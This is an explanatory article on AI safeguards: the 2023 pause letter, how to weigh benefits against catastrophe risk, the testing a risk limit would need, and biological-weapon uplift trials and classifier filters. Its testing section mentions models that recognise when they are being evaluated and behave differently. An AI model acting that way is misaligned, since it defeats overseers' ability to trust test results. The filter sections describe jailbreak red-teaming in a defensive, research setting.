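# Safeguards for advanced AI: what would make its expected effects positive and its risks manageable

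## The conditions set by the 2023 pause letter

Safeguards for advanced AI are technical or institutional measures meant to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. They include chatbot filters, server security, outside audits, and laws that decide who pays for damage. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter proposed a list of such measures and said that nobody should build more powerful systems without good grounds for confidence that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable.

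The letter is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities, so the request did not cover products already on the market or most AI research.

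According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, did not help draft it. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before its embargo ended and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its *FLI Open Letters* page now lists 31,810.

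### Basic terms

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Many developers of frontier models keep the trained parameters (the numbers that training produces, also known as weights) on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. A leak has much the same effect. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments that the Future of Life Institute published three weeks after the letter, gives the example of LLaMA, a Meta model with restricted access that leaked in March 2023 and that anyone could copy from then on.

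*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. In malicious use, a person deliberately causes harm with the help of an AI system, for instance by running a scam or working on a biological weapon. Loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction, means that AI systems act against human intent and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

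Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. Better alignment should make loss of control less likely. It does less to prevent misuse, since a model that does what its user wants will also help a fraudster, unless the developer has set a limit against it and that limit works. Residual risk is the danger that remains once all the safeguards are in place. For a powerful general-purpose system it is unlikely to be zero, and much of the debate over safety standards concerns how much of it anyone may accept on behalf of everyone else.

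### Two standards of safety

Under the letter's general standard, laboratories should develop powerful AI only once there is confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. That confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of the system's potential effects. A system that could upset an economy or help someone build a weapon would therefore need far more evidence than a small upgrade to a translation tool.

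The letter's plan for the six-month pause includes a stricter standard. Under this plan, laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit and oversee, and any system that follows the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal law, where it is the standard of proof required for a conviction.

Calling risks "manageable" allows for some residual risk and for weighing harm against benefit. "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is a stricter standard because it allows almost no residual risk, doesn't take benefits into account, and doesn't relax for systems with smaller effects. Suppose some people use a model to write fraudulent emails, but its developer catches most of them and closes their accounts, and the model does a lot of good elsewhere. A sensible person could call its effects positive and its risks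 manageable, but it would be very odd to call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt while the fraud continues. The letter describes current models as ones that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and it is hard to see what evidence about such a model could have met the stricter standard in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute did not consistently require safety beyond a reasonable doubt. A footnote in the letter cites as legal precedent an OECD principle that AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A system can meet that requirement and still carry a reasonable amount of risk, so the precedent supports a standard much closer to "manageable". The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* makes safety beyond a reasonable doubt the condition for ending the pause. A few pages later, however, it recommends certifying developers who show they have taken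 appropriate steps to reduce risk, disclose "any residual risks deemed tolerable" and have procedures to limit harm, which again amounts to requiring manageable risk. Neither document puts a number on tolerable risk.

### The seven measures and the seven recommendations

Besides the protocols, the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to build a governance system with at least seven parts. *Policymaking in the Pause* also makes seven recommendations, but they do not match those parts one to one.

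| The letter, March 2023 | The policy brief, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| New and capable regulatory authorities for AI | Capable national AI agencies |
| Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Regulated access to computing power |
| Provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real from synthetic content and to track model leaks | Two separate recommendations: measures to prevent and track model leaks; standards for AI-generated content and recommendations |
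| A robust auditing and certification ecosystem | Mandatory third-party auditing and certification for specific systems |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Liability for harm caused by AI |
| Robust public funding for technical safety research | More funding for technical safety research |
| Well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No counterpart |

The total stays at seven because the brief splits the letter's watermarking measure in two and drops the institutions for coping with disruption. The omission is strange because the brief's introduction warns that AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, yet none of the recommendations would set up a body to deal with that.

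The brief is more demanding than the letter in other areas. The letter included "tracking" of computing power (compute), but the Future of Life Institute now wanted governments to grant access to large amounts of it only after a comprehensive risk assessment, and to regulate chips so that their built-in software could alert authorities to an unauthorised training run. The Institute also proposed strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, which means that they pay for harm whether or not they were careless, and joint liability where a developer had authorised another company's use of the model, so that a victim could claim from either. It expanded the entry on AI-generated content to include laws that require chatbots to disclose what they are and a duty for AI systems to put the user's interests first.

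The letter was about training, but certification under the brief comes before deployment, when the model already exists and somebody could steal it. Of the brief's recommendations, the rule on access to compute would most directly stop a developer before training starts.

### Objections and replies in 2023

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study the harm that AI systems already do. On 31 March, three days after the letter's release, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered it in a statement from DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. The first source in the letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper by the same four people. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of other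 people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrasted the letter's fears with harms that were already happening. The letter warned of machine-made propaganda, but they were more concerned that people trust automated output too readily. The news site CNET, for example, had used a tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the letter's fear that all jobs would end, they cited artists whose work companies had used without payment and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT at less than two dollars an hour. They also pointed out that pausing new models does nothing about the ones already in use.

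In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute called these harms "deeply concerning", named several of them, and denied that work on them competes with work on future systems. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that both kinds of risk need study and that damage to people alive today is the more tangible of the two. These statements answer the charge of indifference, but the pause itself would not have addressed models already deployed, so the case there rests on the governance measures. Liability and content marking would help with some present harms, but neither list of measures includes the disclosure of training data that DAIR wanted.

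Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected instead that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He was speaking at an MIT event in April, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and added that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, described the difficulty of defining which systems to pause. Somebody would have to choose a measure of size, set the threshold and do the measuring. Developers might also stay under the threshold by finding ways to build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

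The Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not specify. The proxy has since become somewhat less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, although more computation in that first stage still helps. A threshold based only on the size of the initial run would therefore miss some of the progress the pause was meant to halt. Although Altman had wanted more detail, in May 2023, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted, he signed a 22-word statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no measures.

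Critics also questioned whether a moratorium could be enforced. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it and they would be halting a technology they did not understand. Other critics in the article doubted that China or Russia would stop. The Brookings commentary added that no US federal or state body had clear legal authority to order a moratorium, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. It argued that nuclear programmes need rare materials and equipment, while AI needs data and computing power, which are easy to get and have many innocent uses.

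The institute had the stronger argument on that last point, at least for the largest models. Training GPT-4 or its rivals took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and *Policymaking in the Pause* describes a highly centralised supply chain for such chips, which governments could monitor. But governments had yet to create the monitoring that the brief recommended, so it could not have been used to police a pause that began in the spring of 2023.

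The other replies were about incentives. The Future of Life Institute argued that very few companies could train such models, that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure each felt to keep going, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA under agreed rules. The comparison is loose, since the AI companies had large commercial stakes in not stopping. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, came close to conceding this in MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), where he said that a company that paused alone would lose to its competitors, so governments had to make everyone pause.

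That view has since gained support inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, July 2026). Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them early signatories, and heard back from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. They signed to give cautious developers some cover, to push regulators to act, or to get the public's attention. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that these people would not have seen the objection about enforcement, even if correct,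 as a reason not to sign.

No pause followed. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. But companies and governments have since tried each of the letter's seven measures in some form.

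## How to weigh expected benefits against the risk of catastrophe

The pause letter's standard, that effects should be positive and risks manageable, contains two tests. The first requires a developer to weight each of a system's benefits and harms by its probability and check that the benefits total more than the harms. The second requires the probability of a catastrophe to stay below a fixed limit, whatever the benefits.

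Suppose a system brings benefits worth 10 units and has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units, so the expected effect is +5, or +4.5 if the catastrophe also wipes out the benefits. Its expected effect is positive, but any limit on the chance of catastrophe stricter than 5% would rule it out. A system can also meet such a limit and still do more harm than good on average. For example, a trivial product worth 0.01 units, with a 1-in-2,000 chance of the same catastrophe, would satisfy a limit of 1 in 1,000, but its expected harm is 0.05 units.

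### When a delay is worth its cost

Many safeguards take time, and a safeguard that causes delay is worthwhile when it prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. If a year's delay causes a loss of 1 unit and halves the risk of a 100-unit loss, then at an initial risk of p it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × p × 100, or 50p. That exceeds 1 only if p is above 2%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the risk. If the year removed only a tenth of the risk, the delay would be worthwhile only if p were above 10%.

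The same rule determines when the developer should stop waiting. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each year, the first year of delay prevents 2.5 units of expected loss and the second prevents 1.25, while each year gives up 1 unit. A third year would prevent only about 0.6, so the developer should go ahead after two years, when the risk is 1.25%. Even when expected-value reasoning supports delay, then, the developer normally ends up knowingly accepting the remaining risk.

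All of this assumes that someone can estimate how much would be lost through delay and through catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth delaying humanity's spread through space by more than 10 million years. Each year of delay is a real loss, because the energy of other stars could support an enormous number of lives. But a year is a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, and extinction would lose all of it.

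That calculation counts everyone who could ever live. People alive now can't wait 10 million years, or even 100, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated what would be best for them alone. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

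These cutoffs are for a choice between launching now and never launching. They don't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk when a safer launch might be possible later, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates a case in which safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. In that case, people now alive should launch immediately if the risk starts at 5%, wait eight months if it starts at 20%, and wait a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

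With 40 years left on average, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of waiting, so waiting helps only while safety work cuts the risk by at least roughly two percentage points a year. At the assumed rate of progress, the yearly reduction falls below that once the risk is down to about 19%. Under the model, launching is therefore best at that point, but almost any fixed limit on risk would forbid a launch with that chance of killing everyone.

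The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of the world's population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the same formula uses the present death rate, the launch should wait until the risk is about 6%.

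If future generations count too, the deaths of individuals during the wait hardly affect the total, because other people are born. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. In Binder's (2021) *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it is best to launch once another year of safety work would add no more to humanity's chance of survival than this outside danger would take away. The last row of the table assumes an outside danger of 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

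| Who counts | Chance lost per year of waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's simple model | 2.5% | About 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, present death rate | 0.8% | About 6% | About 11 years |
| All future generations | 0.1% (assumed) | About 1% | About 29 years |

The best launch time also depends heavily on other assumptions. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work cannot reduce it, the best choice under the simple model is to launch at once. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch. If, in addition, life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

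In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which assume that safety research goes much faster once researchers have the finished system to study, the best strategy is usually to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. In one scenario, with such a system five years away and a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is about nine months. This pause would come much later than the one the 2023 letter called for. It would also require a developer far enough ahead to stop at that point, and Bostrom notes that any lead over competitors currently amounts to a few months. The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move into military programmes, or chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

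In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom called *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One reader on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Someone replied there that counting only existing people is not the right view all things considered, but may be one part of a better one. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means nobody should use the 97% figure or the short waiting times as a policy recommendation.

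### Growth and attitudes to risk

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with economic growth instead. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Because growth is ten times the risk, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar benefits them less.

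How fast the value of a year of life rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use the AI for 40 years. By then consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. At a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start using the AI in either case, because the ratio of growth to risk is then five, which is less than the six years' consumption that a year of life is already worth.

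In a second model, society faces the whole risk on the day it adopts the technology. The table shows the largest risk society should accept.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. Americans are already close enough to that limit that, at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Jones points out that a lower death rate, by contrast, can be compared directly with extinction risk because both are chances of dying, and that its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth, and the first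 column is the relevant one for anyone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life.

Jones also tested the effect of giving future generations more weight. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, this lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not reduce mortality. If AI halved the death rate, the extra weight raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

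The 91% seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, where concern for future people was a reason for patience, because the two arguments compare different choices. Jones compares adopting the technology now with never adopting it, so a refusal deprives all later generations of longer lives. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, those generations still get the benefits, only later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered, and that the calculation applies once the risk can't be lowered further. The 91% is therefore no reason to hurry if waiting is possible and makes the launch safer.

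Both of Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, since each individual faces the same odds either way. Jones notes that many people would consider the first much worse. Building that view into the models would lower every figure in the table.

### Fixed limits on risk

An expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. In Bostrom's analysis, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so any single date imposes a gamble on some people that they would rationally refuse. If a developer with money at stake does the calculation, it can make almost any risk look worthwhile by assuming a large enough benefit. A fixed limit on risk prevents this, although the developer can still underestimate the risk.

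Other industries have such limits. Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, or roughly two in a million per person per year. American and European aviation regulators expect makers of large airliners to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which in their guidance means about one in a billion per hour of flight.

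In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025), of the campaign group Control AI, proposes similar limits for AI. Developers of models above a certain size would have to prove to a regulator that they are keeping the risk of extinction below an acceptable level, which an international body would choose. At present, Miotti argues, auditors have to show that a model is dangerous. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to produce the proof developers would need.

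Other proposals don't use probabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans for treaties and finds that most set their limits in computing power, with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. One plan refers to "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk but attaches no numbers to either. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but inspectors can measure it, which they can't do with the probability of catastrophe.

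Critics of fixed limits can point out that going without AI isn't safe either. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. A patient who will soon die without an operation may sensibly accept a 5% chance of dying during it, a risk that no airline passenger would tolerate. How well the comparison fits depends on how much AI would improve people's chances of survival and whether waiting would make it safer to develop. Unlike the patient, most people would also be unable to refuse the risk.

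Regulators would also have to decide what the limit applies to. For airliners, the limit is set per flight hour, but a limit for AI could apply to each model, each company or each year. Suppose every new frontier model has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and developers release 50 a year. Each model looks fairly safe on its own, but the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 39%.

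A further difficulty is that safety standards usually start from a product's intended use and operating conditions. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding software. They note that researchers have adapted risk-management frameworks from nuclear power and aviation to AI, but they find no stable scientific consensus to build on.

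### How much testing a limit would need

If regulators agreed on a maximum failure rate, a developer would have to show that its system met it. The obvious way is to run many tests and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small.

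A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, the three million rises to about 4.7 million. If the developer fixes the fault, the result is strictly speaking a new system and the count starts again. The aviation limit would need three billion hours of flight, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that a part and its backups all fail together. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

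The formula also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use, and tests of AI rarely meet either condition. Testers often write many versions of the same few ideas. Suppose three million test prompts are really 3,000 ideas in 1,000 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 3,000 independent trials, which support a limit no stricter than 1 in 1,000. In practice, the wordings don't always succeed or fail together. Scholefield and colleagues note that changes to a prompt can noticeably alter a model's results, so a run without failures on one set of wordings may not carry over to another.

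Misuse also breaks the assumption, because a criminal searches for a prompt that works and can then reuse it or share it. A weakness that only one prompt in ten million would expose may do no harm until someone finds that prompt, but the system may then fail every time someone uses it. Some models also show evaluation awareness, which means they recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in three million tests may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Nobody can estimate the probability of the worst outcomes from repeated trials, because there is only one world in which to release a system.

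Scholefield and colleagues report that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. They can still reveal that it is dangerous, and Bostrom included such tests in one set of models, where a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five. The tests helped modestly in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. They cut the average risk at launch by at most 3.6 percentage points, and in two scenarios that risk rose slightly because good results led to earlier launches. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. No realistic number of tests can establish a one-in-a-million limit, so some developers and regulators use safety cases, which are structured arguments that combine test results with other evidence.

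### Expert estimates of the risk

Without a measured failure rate, the calculations depend on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, according to Miotti. A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, covered more than 2,500 researchers with papers in leading AI venues. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports the survey's median estimate as 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and its mean as above 10%. Jones uses a baseline of 1% over roughly the next decade, which is intended to be conservative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it.

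These estimates are not all for the same event. Amodei's includes disasters short of extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence. The survey and Amodei's estimate also predate the systems of 2026. There is no record of past catastrophes of this kind to check the estimates against, so it is hard to say that one expert is better calibrated than another.

In the example at the start of this section, with a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 100, the system breaks even at a risk of 10%. Jones's 1% gives an expected effect of +9, the survey's lower median gives +5, and the top of Amodei's range gives −15. The experts' estimates therefore lead to different decisions about whether to build the system. The choice of average also changes the decision, since the median is 5% but the mean is above 10% because some respondents gave very large numbers. Someone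 who wants to maximise expected value and trusts all respondents equally should use the mean.

The disagreement matters less for the other two calculations. Delaying a year to halve the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, so everyone in this group except Jones would favour the delay, provided that it really does halve the risk. Under a limit of one in a million, it makes no difference whose estimate is right, since even 1% is 10,000 times the limit.

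Society can also spend money to lower the risk, and Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much would be reasonable. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. Jones's baseline assumes that half the risk cannot be reduced and that spending a whole year's output would remove only half of the rest. Even so, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When Jones varied the assumptions, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most cases, even with no weight on future generations. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

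The exceptions were mostly cases in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The effect of spending is harder to judge than the level of risk, because Jones had to assume how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

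## Filters against help with biological weapons

Researchers have tried to measure how much risk is reduced by filters that stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. For most other safeguards, such estimates are guesses. Without effective filters, a model could give someone with little training the guidance they would otherwise need from an expert to make a pathogen. A contagious disease can kill people far from the original attack, so developers have to worry about even one malicious user among millions.

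Anthropic uses two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. It had judged the same of an earlier model, Mythos 5, but said this was much less clear than for the models before it. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

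### How much AI helps a novice

Researchers use "uplift" to mean what a model adds to a person's abilities beyond public tools such as internet search. Early warnings came from written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. A good test score doesn't show that a beginner could use the answers, so trials with people are also needed.

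AI helps novices substantially on computer-based biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

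The laboratory results are much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

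With only nine finishers, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that surveyed forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The models of mid-2025 were probably well short of a fivefold uplift.

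Those models are now more than a year old, so part of the result may no longer hold. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on a step that needed no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Novices may also be the wrong group to focus on. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology could gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

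In a third kind of trial, people write an attack plan, which experts then grade. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one run for Amazon, with 527 non-experts spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used a pre-release model and others had only internet search, and the graders didn't know which plans came from which group. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised scores by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. The uplift was material in the radiological scenario but not in biology, although the experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as containing expert-level instruction. Amazon then changed the model's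 training and its content filter, and the model fell below the threshold on a retest.

The rule makes a false alarm unlikely, but it would miss a model that helped people start a plan without improving one they already had. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are opinions about what would have worked.

A filter can't remove more risk than the unfiltered model would have added. If the laboratory trial's results are accurate for the models of 2025, filters on those models removed little risk. Filters should matter more for the models of 2026, but such trials take so long to run and publish that developers have to decide on safeguards before the results are available.

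### Five layers of protection

Developers apply the earliest safeguard before training, by removing dangerous material from the text that the model will learn from. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that this filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. But the datasets are so large that developers can't be sure of finding all the dangerous material, and the same knowledge may be valuable to legitimate users.

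Developers then train the model to refuse. Human raters score its answers, and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Bengio and colleagues found that this training has improved but that attackers routinely devise new attacks.

For that reason some companies add classifiers, which are separate programs that check the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and uses a language model to generate many examples of each. It trains one classifier on these examples to screen what users type and another to screen the model's answer as it appears, so the system can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger comes up, Anthropic can update the list and retrain the classifiers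 without changing the model.

Account checks let a company treat users differently. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers, and it offers Mythos 5.1 directly only to people and organisations it has vetted, much as developers restrict models that are good at finding software flaws. The last layer is monitoring after release. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for attacks that the real-time ones missed. Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5, the widely available version of Mythos 5, must let the company keep their data for 30 days, which leaves time for such checks.

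Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the previous level, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the stricter level must make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic wants both defences to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers.

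The company had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. It applied them because its policy requires the stricter level whenever it can't yet show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a small trial of planning ability that was part of the evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using a version of Claude without safeguards and others using only basic internet resources. The institute looked at seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for this company.

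According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also could not rule out, from their own tests later in 2025, that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and both added tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. In OpenAI's filter, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines them. All three companies set their own thresholds and ran the tests that triggered the protections, so a company that had judged its model harmless could have released it without them.

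### How well the classifiers work

In Anthropic's automated test of its first constitutional classifiers, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by about 23%, which made them awkward to use in a commercial product.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system to fix this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The main saving in computation comes from a probe, a very simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can run on every conversation. When its score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier scores the question and answer together, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different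 mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to attack it and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A flaw counted as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) |
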